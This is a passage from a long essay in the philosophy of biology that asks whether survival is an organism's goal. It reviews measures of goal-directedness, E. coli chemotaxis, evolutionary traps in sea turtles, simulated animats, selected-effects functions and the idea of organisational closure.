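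Attractors can also be temporary, which helps explain the narrower goals of step 5. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors in an animal's movement and perception, linked by chains of means and ends to maintaining the whole organism. Finding a water hole could be such a goal, since it stops organising the animal's behaviour once the animal has drunk.

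### Measuring plasticity and persistence

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it may be possible to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put numbers on Nagel's two properties. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

N is the number of moves something makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would bring it closer if it moved at random. The score is about 0 for random movement and 1 for movement that always gets closer to the goal. The correction for chance matters near walls, where even something moving at random has to head back towards the middle.

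Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the average increase in path length for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that always heads straight for its goal travels one more unit for each unit further away it starts, so it scores 1. A slower or more roundabout traveller scores lower.

Lee and McShea first applied the formulas to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a narrow channel, with a chemical attractant that grew more concentrated towards one end. They filmed the bacteria and used their positions every half second. Over most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04. With R at 0.5, this means roughly 52 per cent of moves went towards the attractant and 48 per cent away. The bacteria swim straight for a while, turn in a random direction, and swim straight again. They swim for longer when the concentration is rising, and this slight bias is enough to carry a population up the gradient.

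The bacteria's plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. Lee and McShea chose the lines themselves and counted only bacteria that reached them during the recording, which left out many that started far away or wandered. They think this had little effect on the result.

In the second experiment, a person searched a metal plate with one finger for a hidden source of heat, 40 times. Persistence varied between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, and was higher once the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was about 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to the search. The bacteria had lower persistence than the person but higher plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. They don't conclude that bacteria are better than people at anything, since the two tasks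 were so different.

The formulas cannot solve the equilibrium problem, and Lee and McShea say that no score settles whether a system has a goal. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup would creep to the bottom without overshooting. Every move would bring it closer and its path would be as short as possible, so it would score 1 for both properties, higher than the bacteria and the person.

The bacterial experiment poses a difficulty for the survival argument because *E. coli* cannot metabolise the attractant in the channel. The bacteria were swimming persistently towards something that would not feed them. In nature, following such chemicals presumably does lead bacteria to food, but the experiment measures how strongly the attractant directs them and provides no evidence that survival does. Wright's plankton raised the same difficulty, since they track light whatever the benefit may be.

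### Scrambling a system's information

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a test that deals with survival directly. A system's state often carries information about its surroundings, and they call the part that helps the system continue existing *semantic information*. To find it, they imagine scrambling the match between the system and its surroundings, then letting events continue. If the system is then less able to stay in existence, the information was helping it.

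Three of their examples show how this works. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled after a year as if they had stayed put. If we move hurricanes to other places with warm seas and cool air, after an hour they will be much as they would have been anyway. But if we take birds that remember where they hid food in a forest and put them in random surroundings, more of them will die over the next year, because their memories no longer match where the food is.

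To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how far a system still exists, which they call its viability, V. They use negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. V is 0 if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and −10 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states. A body is alive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, so if its state becomes very uncertain, it is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is V at some later time without the scrambling, minus V at the same time with it. This value can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

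Partial scrambling shows which information matters for survival. Suppose an animal has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, and one of them is which of two places has food. Scrambling the other 1,000 bits doesn't affect its survival, so the animal has one bit of semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated a creature that starts out knowing which of five places has food, which takes about 2.3 bits. Only about 1.4 of these bits were semantic, because three of the places were so close that the creature could eat immediately, and confusing them did it no harm.

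A thermostat does badly on this test. If its sensor gave random readings, the room would become too hot or too cold, but the thermostat would remain intact. Unlike a bacterium's information, a thermostat's information doesn't help it continue to exist, and plasticity and persistence don't capture this difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an intermediate case, an artificial pancreas that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Its information keeps the person wearing it alive.

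Negative entropy is a rough measure of existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so something could turn from one into the other while its entropy stayed the same. If we know which states are viable, we can instead use the probability of being in one of them. Suppose the foraging animal has three units of energy, food lies three steps to its left or right with equal probability, and it remembers which. It walks to the food and lives. If we scramble its memory, it has a one-half chance of walking the wrong way and starving, so the information adds one half to its probability of survival.

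Now suppose the food is only one step away. An animal that sets off the wrong way can turn round and still reach it with its last unit of energy. Scrambling its memory therefore doesn't affect its survival over those three turns, and it scores no better than a rock. The result depends on how close the animal is to death, as well as on what sort of thing it is.

Lucky survivors raise a further problem. If children build sandcastles all over a beach and the tide washes away the lower ones, the castles still standing are all above the tide line. The next tide will not reach them there, but it would destroy many of them if they were moved to random spots on the beach. By the scrambling test, the castles' match with their surroundings helps to keep them in existence, although they did nothing to produce that match.

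Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the test deals with this by leaving the starting match alone and scrambling only the information the system goes on picking up from its surroundings. A bacterium keeps sampling the water and adjusting its swimming, so the scrambling would make it less likely to survive. A sandcastle on dry sand picks up nothing that affects whether it stands. I think this is the best single test for separating organisms from the marble, the rock and the thermostat. It shows that the bacterium uses information in a way that results in its survival, but not that its behaviour is *for* survival.

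Survival may be the scientist's standard rather than the system's own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise other theories for assigning goals from outside, but they admit that the scientist also picks their viability measure. They argue that the measure applies to any physical system, and that almost any other goal requires the system to go on existing. But a marble also has to exist to reach the bottom of a bowl, so this requirement shows that existence is useful for having goals, not that existence is itself a goal.

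In some later applications, the standard comes from outside. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* (2023) adapts the method to artificial cells that are not yet alive, such as cells that respond to chemical signals by making a toxin that kills cancer cells. These cells have no life to maintain, so their score depends on how well they complete a task researchers have set.

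### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a more ambitious theory, the free energy principle. According to this principle, anything that persists acts *as if* it were trying to avoid surprise. The surprise of a sensory state s is

−ln p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of that state under a model of the organism and its world. A state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. Nobody has to feel surprised. A body temperature of 30 °C is surprising for a human in this sense because living humans are so rarely that cold.

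An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. *Free energy* is a quantity that it can work with instead:

F = −ln p(s) + D.

D measures how far the organism's present guess about the causes is from the best possible guess, and it is never negative. F is therefore never lower than the surprise, so keeping F low keeps the surprise low. The organism can lower F by improving its guess, which reduces D, or by acting so that it senses something more probable, as a cold person does by putting on a coat.

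The obvious criticism is that this covers too much. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in its most probable state, and so is a boulder on a hillside. If "persisting" means staying in a thing's typical states, then whatever persists will have low surprise more or less by definition. Step 2 of the argument, that survivors have so far behaved within the limits, has the same problem.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, grant that the weather and evolution also fit the description, but add that not everything that fits it has goals in the way that people do. So they grade systems by how far in time their models reach. Some systems reduce free energy only in the moment, while others can work out what would happen if they acted differently and choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. On this view, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

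Looking further ahead can help an animal survive. The foraging animal has to look four turns ahead to recognise every fatal move open to it. But it can also avoid every fatal move without planning, by walking to the food and staying there. Beni and Friston would give an animal that does this a low grade, although nothing in that small world is better at staying alive. Planning would start to matter if the food moved.

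Their grading therefore separates people from bacteria better than it separates bacteria from the weather. To lengthen its swims as the concentration rises, *E. coli* needs to compare the current concentration with the recent one, but it doesn't need to consider what would happen if it swam somewhere else. If goals require a model of alternatives, the bacterium probably has no goals. That would be a serious problem for step 4, which says that every organism already has survival as its goal.

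The principle also leaves open where the standard of success comes from. An animal that has starved for most of its life is usually hungry, so if p(s) were only how often it had been in each state, a full stomach would be surprising. The model has to assign high probability to the states in which an animal of its kind can live. The formula for surprise doesn't explain why an animal would have such a model, though natural selection might.

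### Whether goals depend on an observer

All these tests require somebody to decide what the system includes. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that this decision makes a goal appear. In her account, goal-directed behaviour takes a system from many possible initial states to a few possible final ones, so its entropy falls. Since the basic laws of physics preserve information, the details of the initial state must have gone elsewhere. The system looks goal-directed only if the observer draws its boundary to exclude whatever now holds those details.

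Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, so eventually all the gas is on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas sees it reach the same final state from any starting state, as if shrinking were its goal. But the demon's memory holds a record of where each molecule started. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears. Similarly, she suggests, a plant seems to aim at growth partly because we don't count the dirt it leaves on the ground each autumn as part of the plant.

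Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also give the observer a large role, for practical reasons. They say a system has a goal whenever tools that assume goals, such as control theory and behavioural science, are good at predicting and controlling it. By this standard a thermostat is an agent. They cite an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. The experimenters did not have to direct each cell, and Levin and Resnik take this as a sign that the tissue itself pursues an end. But a single spark can also start a forest fire that burns for weeks, so a large effect from a small intervention can't by itself show that a system has a goal.

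MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), who are interested in the possible dangers of AI, have tried to make the link between goals and observers' hypotheses more exact. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a measure of how goal-directed a system is relative to a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how desirable they are, or to a whole class of such functions. With a measure like this, supporting the survival argument would require evidence that survival accounts for an organism's behaviour better than rival goals such as "follow this chemical" or "leave offspring".

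Bedau argues that goals can't depend on anyone's interest in them. If they did, there would have been no goals before there were people, and undiscovered species would have none now. Someone can also care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl without giving the marble a goal. These objections count against the view that a goal exists because somebody cares about it, but they are less effective against Samengo, who could say that a boundary exists in principle even if nobody has drawn it.

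A better realist reply to her is that a fact can be relative to a choice without being up to the person who chooses. A city's population depends on where we draw the city limits, but once we have drawn them, our opinions don't affect how many people live inside. Likewise, once we have drawn a boundary around the gas, it is true that the entropy inside falls. Bourrat and Barron give the biological example of stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around a genome only if other stretches supply the necessary proteins. Whether the stretches that depend on these proteins can maintain themselves depends on which environment we consider, but for any particular cell there is a definite answer.

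Levin and Resnik come close to this position themselves. They call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective)", but also fallible and empirical. If observers can be wrong about whether a system has a goal, there must be a fact about whether it does. Bourrat and Barron avoid the difficulty by separating whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to describe it as having them.

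Samengo too concedes that "merits are shared" between observers and the world. She adds that observers attribute purposes only where they can't see where the order comes from, or where keeping track of it would be too much work. That may be true of how people think, but as an account of goals it oddly implies that a biologist who understood everything about a bacterium would have less reason than a beginner to say it was looking for food, even though the bacterium would be doing the same thing.

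The realist still has to explain why some boundaries are better than others. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundary, length of time and starting conditions that give a system the most semantic information, and treating the resulting system as an agent. They leave this search to future work. If the search picked out cells and animals, but not the gas without its demon or half a bacterium with some of the water around it, observers would have discovered those boundaries rather than invented them. For many organisms, the search also has an obvious starting point, since a bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it.

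## How natural selection builds the limits into the organism

In the example of the lucky survivors, 900 animals stood one step from food with one unit of energy left, and about 300 lived because they happened to step the right way. Surviving did not make them any better at choosing. But suppose nine of the 900 can smell food and always step towards it, the rest choose at random, and offspring take after their parents. All nine smellers survive the first round, along with about 297 of the other 891. If the survivors breed until there are 900 again, about 3 per cent of the new population can smell food, up from 1 per cent.

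The ratio of smellers to random choosers triples in every round. After five rounds about 71 per cent of the animals can smell food, and after ten rounds 99.8 per cent can. If we put these animals back in the same position, nearly all of them will step towards the food. The limit has not changed, and any animal that waits or walks away still dies, but almost every animal now contains a mechanism that stops it from doing either.

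The result depends on both inheritance and reproduction. If smelling turned up by chance in 1 per cent of each generation and parents could not pass it on, the limit would go on killing about two thirds of each generation. A smeller that left only a third as many offspring as other survivors would do no better than a random chooser, however safely it lived (see "Whether the first goal is survival or reproduction"). Selection can spread a sense of smell only once some animal has one, so the first smeller has to come from a chance mutation.

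### Internal substitutes for selection

Campbell calls mechanisms like this sense of smell vicarious selectors. In Heylighen's example of the bitter berry, the sense of taste eliminates only a mouthful of food, whereas natural selection would have eliminated the whole animal.

Bitterness is only a rough guide to poison. Suppose that 10 of every 100 berries are deadly, and that 9 of the deadly berries and 18 of the harmless ones taste bitter. An animal that spits out everything bitter wastes 18 good berries and still swallows one deadly one, but the risk from each berry it swallows falls from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. Selection will favour this aversion to bitterness unless food is so scarce that the wasted berries matter more. The animal's distinction between bitter and not bitter therefore differs from the distinction between fatal and survivable, although it exists because some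 berries are fatal.

Heylighen places the first selector in the membrane of the earliest cells, which let useful molecules in and kept harmful ones out. Selectionists can use this example to link the two senses of "constraint". Cells with leaky membranes died because of an external constraint, and the survivors passed on a working membrane, which is an internal constraint. Heylighen says later selectors build on the early ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and an animal that can see the bush and anticipate the pain can avoid touching it.

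He also stresses that these selectors never combine into a single score. Taste, pain and thirst each deal with a separate problem. So an animal may contain nothing that represents "staying alive", even if its selectors together tend to keep it alive.

However, a deadly limit does not always produce a selector. Poisonous, invasive cane toads have spread through Australia. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* reports that after the toads arrived, blacksnakes became less likely to try to eat one, less affected by the poison, and less able to swallow a toad big enough to kill them. Only the first change resembles a vicarious selector. The limit also gave the snakes tougher bodies and smaller gapes, which make them safer but do not give them anything like a new aim, and they may be just as keen to eat toads as before.

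The snakes' new caution might be partly learned. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* found that fish living alongside cane toads are better at avoidance learning, so selection may sometimes favour a readiness to learn what is dangerous over a fixed dislike of it (see "How an organism can learn what keeps it alive").

### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is the organism in which biologists understand a selector of this kind best. It cannot simply steer towards food, because water molecules keep knocking it off course. It is also so small that if its motors stopped, it would coast for less than the width of an atom. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* and Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describe how it copes:

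1. **Run.** The cell has several long filaments, each turned by a rotary motor. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward at 10 to 20 body lengths per second.
2. **Tumble.** When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell thrashes about. It then sets off in a new, random direction.
3. **Detection.** Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid serine. This quickly slows down an enzyme inside the cell that otherwise causes tumbling.
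4. **Comparison.** Over the next few seconds, the cell attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and these bring the enzyme back to its usual activity. The tags lag about four seconds behind, so they reflect how much attractant there was a moment ago. If the receptors are now binding more attractant than the tags match, the concentration has been rising, and the cell tumbles less.

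The cell therefore responds to changes in the amount of food, not to the amount itself. It soon tumbles as often in water with plenty of serine everywhere as it would in water with none. The mechanism regulates how long the cell keeps going in its present direction.

The process also resembles natural selection on a small scale. Tumbling turns the bacterium in random directions, and the comparison cuts short its movement in the bad ones. A wrong direction wastes a little swimming, whereas a bacterium without this mechanism might have starved. Sourjik and Wingreen call the protein network behind this behaviour "evolutionarily optimized at many levels".

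### Adler's experiment

Before a 1969 paper by the biochemist Julius Adler, many researchers thought that bacteria responded to a chemical because it benefited them. On that hypothesis, bacteria would gather around sugar because they were already using it, so their behaviour would follow their own welfare quite directly.

Adler tested this by removing the benefit that an attractant normally provides. He used substances that resemble an attractant but that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, and mutants that could not metabolise a real attractant or could not even concentrate it inside the cell. The bacteria still responded. Hazelbauer, who joined the laboratory while Adler was preparing the paper, explains that the cells had to be recognising the compound itself, which implied that they had specific receptors for it.

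Biologists have good reason to think that natural selection produced this behaviour, though the experiment was not about evolution. If so, selection produced a response to a *sign* of food, which also explains why the bacteria in Lee and McShea's channel swam towards an attractant they could not use.

A bacterium that follows a chemical may still have survival as its goal. No organism can detect directly whether it will be alive tomorrow, so any mechanism that promotes survival has to respond to something present now. Similarly, a ship's captain who steers by a compass is still heading for port. But a captain who learned that the compass was wrong would stop following it, whereas Adler's bacteria went on responding to chemicals that did them no good.

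Some of *E. coli*'s responses are more closely tied to benefit. The University of Utah's overview describes a fifth receptor, Aer, which guides the cell towards oxygen by monitoring the chain of reactions that gives the cell energy. So when *E. coli* swims towards oxygen, it is responding to the effect on its own metabolism, not just to a molecule outside. That effect is still only a sign of benefit, but it is much closer to what keeps the cell alive.

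### Markers

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that reliance on signs, which they call *markers*, is general in biology. A marker is distinct from the object or event that matters to the organism, but it is either a feature of that thing or reliably associated with it, and the organism could use the marker to reach its goal.

The main example is blood clotting. A clot prevents dangerous blood loss after an injury, but the body has no receptor for injuries. Damage to a blood vessel exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall. Platelets, which are cell fragments in the blood, start clotting when their receptors detect a short sequence of three amino acids (glycine, proline and hydroxyproline) that repeats in collagen. A receptor can detect this sequence quickly because it is always the same, even though injuries vary widely and expose different amounts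 of collagen.

An animal also needs a fast signal to stop eating. The point of eating is to get nutrients to the body's tissues, but this commonly takes several hours, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. The stretching of its stomach is one of the things that make it stop earlier.

Hill and colleagues point out that markers make mistakes possible. The same amino-acid sequence can appear on a fatty deposit in an artery when there is no injury. The platelets respond as usual, and the clot may block the artery. Other species can also exploit markers. The Venus flytrap, for example, draws flies into its trap with a smell like food.

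A marker's makeup is in a sense arbitrary, because a different sequence would do just as well if it led to clots at the right times. A sequence that led to faster clotting without more unneeded clots would be better. Hill and colleagues say that selection keeps the good variants of inherited markers and removes the bad ones over generations. An animal can also acquire markers by learning, for example when a sound comes to signal food (see "How bodily needs become particular wants").

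Calling a clot in a healthy artery a mistake assumes that the goal of clotting is to prevent blood loss. Hill and colleagues start from the claim that some goals keep the organism alive, and they know of no argument against it. Their theory explains how an organism can miss such a goal, but not why survival is its goal.

### When signs and outcomes come apart

If the environment changes, a sign that used to lead animals to safety can lead them to their deaths. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*. Sea turtle hatchlings are a well-measured case. They mostly hatch at night on beaches and have to reach the water quickly. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes their movement toward the sea as an innate response that relies mostly on the brighter horizon above the water. Lights from hotels behind a beach may make the inland horizon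 brighter.

*Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) covers a heavily developed stretch of the Florida coast from 2018 to 2023. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of these (36 per cent), the tracks of at least five hatchlings strayed from the route to the sea. On average, just over half the hatchlings from an affected nest went astray, and only 39 per cent of the stray hatchlings reached the water. Researchers generally presume that the others died, but the true share that reached the sea is probably higher because people and tides had wiped out some of the tracks.

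McNally and colleagues did not measure the artificial light at each nest, so they could not link individual deaths to particular lamps. But hatchlings went astray more often on darker nights, when moonlight is weaker relative to the lamps. The county is also unusual, as the average for all of Florida in 2018 was 3 per cent.

A turtle hatchling crawling towards a car park behaves much as its ancestors did when they reached the sea. Its goal seems to be the bright horizon, judging by the tests of plasticity and persistence. If its goal is instead the sea, or survival, then it is failing, and we need something other than its present behaviour to set the standard it fails to meet.

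Heylighen grants that selectors make mistakes, such as accepting a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but says that natural selection weeds out organisms that make them systematically. Selection needs time and suitable variation to do this. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that sea turtles can take decades to mature, which makes the long-term effects of lighting hard to measure. Selection might eventually favour hatchlings that ignore electric light, but a population can die out first. An organism's selectors therefore fit today's limits only as far as these resemble the limits its ancestors faced.

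### Two animats with perfect scores

In an artificial world, an experimenter can keep the limits fixed for as long as they like, and so can ask whether fitting those limits perfectly gives an organism a goal. Larissa Albantakis considers this question in *A Tale of Two Animats*, using the computer experiment with 50 populations and 60,000 generations.

Her simulated creatures, or "animats", live in a grid 16 units by 36, where blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat can move one unit sideways at each step. In the simplest version of the task, it has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness is the number of blocks it deals with correctly. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, all simple switches. Genes determine how these connect and what they do. The first generation has no connections, and each later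 generation descends, with random mutations, from the fitter members of the one before.

Selection does not always produce a perfect regulator, even when the limits on survival never change. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had produced animats with perfect scores. The other 37 had not, although a perfect solution was available.

Albantakis compares two of the perfect animats, each with only two elements between its sensors and motors. In one, signals run only from the sensors through the middle elements to the motors. In the other, the two middle elements also affect each other. An observer could describe both as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and would always be right, because the program selected them by that rule.

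She doubts that we can learn anything about the animats themselves from this description, so she analyzes them with integrated information theory, which measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information that would be lost by cutting the system in two at its weakest point. Φ is zero for the one-way animat, which she describes as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. In the other animat, the two middle elements have a Φ above zero, so by her standard they form a single entity, partly independent of its surroundings.

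Albantakis concludes that high fitness is not enough for having goals, because having them depends on what a system *is*, not only on what it does. She does not claim that the second animat has goals, since she thinks having goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms. Six of the 13 perfect populations had evolved feedback connections, so feedback gave no clear advantage in this task. In a harder task that required more memory, the animats evolved brains with a higher Φ.

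Her comparison shows that animats under the same selection can be equally successful with very different internal structures. It is less clear whether Φ captures the difference that matters for goals. Two switches that hold each other on or off, a basic component of computer memory, affect each other in the required way, but nobody thinks they have goals. The animats also never have to eat or do anything else to keep themselves going.

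### Functions as selected effects

A different answer is that the two animats are alike in the way that matters, because selection favoured catching small blocks in the ancestors of both. This answer follows the *selected-effects* account of function, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and 1990s. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. For example, hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is part of the reason we have hearts.

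The account supplies a standard for success and failure that present behaviour cannot. Nagel's tests could not show that a thermostat with a faulty sensor was holding a room at the wrong temperature. But a heart that has never pumped properly still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, the hatchlings' turn towards a bright horizon has the function of getting them to the sea, even on a lit beach, where it fails to do so.

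Hill and colleagues use "function" differently, to mean what a part contributes to a system now. A biologist can test for this by removing or altering the part. Removing the platelets' receptor would show that it contributes both to clotting after a wound and to some blocked arteries. Only the history of selection explains why the receptor is for clotting after a wound.

The selected-effects account partly supports treating survival as the organism's first goal, since selection favoured many traits because they kept animals alive. But these effects form a chain. Turning towards the brighter horizon takes the hatchling to the sea, which keeps it alive, which lets it breed. Okasha notes that when one effect leads to another and the later one gives an advantage, the earlier one does too. Singling out one of them as *the* function is partly a matter of convention. The account therefore distinguishes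 reaching the sea from reaching the car park, but gives no obvious reason to put survival ahead of the other links in the chain.

### An organism with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. If the lightning produced an *E. coli* bacterium instead, it would run and tumble, compare concentrations over four seconds, and swim towards food. No experiment could distinguish it from an ordinary *E. coli*. But it would have no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account its receptors would have no function and it could not malfunction. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

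Millikan and Neander accept the consequence. They were trying to say what functions are in actual biology, not to capture everything people would say about imaginary cases. Similarly, a chemist who says that water is H₂O isn't troubled by an imaginary liquid that merely looks and tastes like water. Ordinary bacteria resemble one another because they share a history, so we can learn about the rest by studying one, whereas the swamp bacterium resembles them by accident.

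This seems a fair defence of a theory of function, but the same difficulty arises in ordinary evolution. The first nine animals that could smell food had gained that ability by mutation. It saved their lives, but no ancestor had benefited from it, so on this theory it had no function. Their descendants smell food in the same way, yet their sense of smell does have a function. A defender can reply that a function is meant to explain why a trait is there, and the benefit of smelling food helps explain why the descendants have the ability but not why the first nine animals had it.

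The reply works because it treats function as a fact about origins. But step 4 of the argument requires survival to be the organism's goal now. Someone could distinguish goals from functions and say that the swamp bacterium has the goal of reaching food but no functions. If so, history can explain how an organism came to have its goals, but it isn't what makes them goals. An organisational theorist would say that the swamp bacterium also has functions, from its first moment.

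### Whether selection presupposes striving

Another objection is that selection comes too late to explain why organisms have goals at all. Stephen L. Talbott argues in *Evolution and the Purposes of Life*, a 2017 essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, that natural selection can act only on organisms that already feed, repair themselves, survive and reproduce. These are the activities that looked purposeful and needed explaining, so explaining them by selection assumes them. Talbott quotes the philosopher Grace de Laguna, who wrote in 1962 that selection can operate on organisms only "as teleonomic systems".

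He also complains that people treat natural selection as an agent that makes things. He thinks it is only a name for the pattern of how organisms live, die and leave offspring. A selectionist can agree. In the example of the smelling animals, all that happened was that some animals starved and others bred, but the population still ended up with a sense of smell that most of its ancestors had lacked.

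One of Talbott's examples is harder to explain in this way. A certain flatworm rights itself with a spiral twist when turned upside down. A triangular piece cut from its middle and laid upside down cannot do the twist. Instead it curls one edge under, grips the surface, and flops over by contracting. Presumably none of the worm's ancestors did this, so selection cannot have favoured this particular movement.

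But selection can favour a mechanism that produces new movements. Every bacterium that finds food by running and tumbling follows a path that no ancestor took. Perhaps the flatworm's tissues keep contracting in various ways until the underside touches something. Talbott's essay doesn't rule this out, and he says he offers no hypothesis of his own about where the purposiveness of organisms comes from.

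The animats are a partial answer to the main charge. They began with no connections between their sensors and motors, so they could not respond to a falling block, let alone strive to catch it. Selection and mutation still produced populations that caught every small block and avoided every large one. So selection can start with creatures that pursue no goal and produce creatures that behave as though they do. It requires copying, inherited variation, and differences in how often the variants get copied.

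In that experiment, however, the computer did the copying. Real organisms have to stay intact and gather materials before they can reproduce, and the animats cannot show how this began. Talbott's objection is a good one here, and some who rely on selection have already partly conceded it. Heylighen starts with self-production and brings in selection afterwards. He compares an organism to a river or a flame, which lasts only while something flows through it. Gravity drives the river from outside, but in living things, he says, evolution has refined the external force into an internal drive. On his account, then, the first cells were already producing their own parts when selection began to refine them, and the way such a cell works has to explain how they did it.

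## How an organism maintains the conditions of its own existence

Organisational theorists trace an organism's goal to the way it currently makes and repairs its own parts. An *E. coli* assembled by lightning would immediately start replacing worn-out enzymes and patching its membrane, so in their view it would have the goal of staying alive from its first moment.

### Self-production

This view grew out of Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. According to *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021), they held that the processes of an autopoietic system must depend on one another, form a unit, and determine which interactions with the surroundings are possible for the system. The smallest example they recognised was a cell inside its membrane. The cell keeps replacing its molecules, but the pattern of production stays the same.

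Maturana and Varela called self-producing systems "purposeless" and held that purposes exist only in an observer's description. So someone can accept that every cell produces itself and still deny that it has a goal. Varela later changed his mind and argued, in a posthumously published article with Andreas Weber, that purpose is intrinsic to life. Di Paolo welcomed the change but thought it broke with the original theory. He wanted to build up to ideas like purpose from purely descriptive terms.

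Busseniers and colleagues define self-maintenance precisely enough to calculate it. A set of chemicals is *closed* if its reactions produce nothing outside the set. It is *self-maintaining* if every reaction in it can run at least once without a net loss of any chemical.

A set of reactions can make every chemical it uses and still run down. Suppose two molecules of *a* combine into one of *b*, and one *b* turns back into one *a*. Eight molecules of *a* then make four of *b*, which turn into four of *a*. These make two of *b*, and so on until a single *a* remains with nothing to combine with. If the first reaction runs v₁ times and the second v₂ times, the amount of *a* changes by v₂ − 2v₁ and the amount of *b* by v₁ − v₂. For the cycle to sustain itself, neither amount can fall, so v₂ must be at least 2v₁ and at most v₁, which is impossible if both reactions run.

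If one *b* turns into one *c*, and one *c* turns back into one *b*, the set counts as self-maintaining. But two chemicals that keep turning into each other do not seem to be pursuing anything, so this test of self-maintenance is too easy to pass.

### Closure of constraints

The Earth's water cycle has the same weakness. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers and lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds. Some philosophers have accepted that this gives the cycle a purpose. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, disagree because the cycle does not make the things that guide it. For example, the slope of the ground directs the river, but the river did not create the slope. A river does dig its own bed, but the water would keep circulating even if it didn't.

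They therefore separate processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which channel the processes. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined constraints more exactly, as Cuciniello (2026) explains in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*. A constraint influences a process that leaves it unchanged over the period that matters. For example, an artery directs the blood and is practically the same after a heartbeat as before it. Over a longer period, such as a year, the body replaces cells in the artery's wall, so on that timescale the wall is the product of a process that other constraints channel.

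A set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends for its existence on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. Three constraints in a simplified cell show how this works:

| Constraint | What it does | What keeps it in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Holds the cell's contents together | New lipids, from reactions that the lipid-making enzymes speed up |
| Lipid-making enzymes | Speed up the reactions that turn nutrients into lipids | Ribosomes, which build new enzymes |
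| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | The membrane, which stops their building materials from drifting away |

The loop can be closed and still need nutrients from outside, because closure concerns only the constraints, while matter and energy flow through. But if a technician supplied the cell with ready-made lipids, none of these three constraints would depend on the lipid-making enzymes any longer, and the set would not be closed.

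The heart, lungs and blood vessels form a similar loop in a larger body. The heart pumps blood through the vessels, the lungs load it with oxygen, and the vessels carry the oxygen to tissues that include the heart muscle and the walls of the lungs. Outside the body, heart muscle starts to die within hours. A car engine may also drive the pump that supplies its fuel, but the engine and pump don't build or repair each other, and both would stay intact for years on a shelf.

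The survival argument requires a link between internal and external constraints, and closure supplies one. Low oxygen limits the survival of an oxygen-dependent bacterium because the bacterium needs oxygen to power the loop that rebuilds its parts. The organism's organisation therefore helps determine which states are viable.

### From upkeep to a goal

Mossio and Bich's case for calling survival a goal comes down to this:

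1. An organism's activity has effects. A beating heart, for example, circulates blood.
2. Some of these effects help to maintain the conditions on which the organism's existence depends.
3. If a system maintains its own conditions of existence through constraints that it produces itself, those conditions are its goal.
4. So an organism's goal is the conditions of its own existence.

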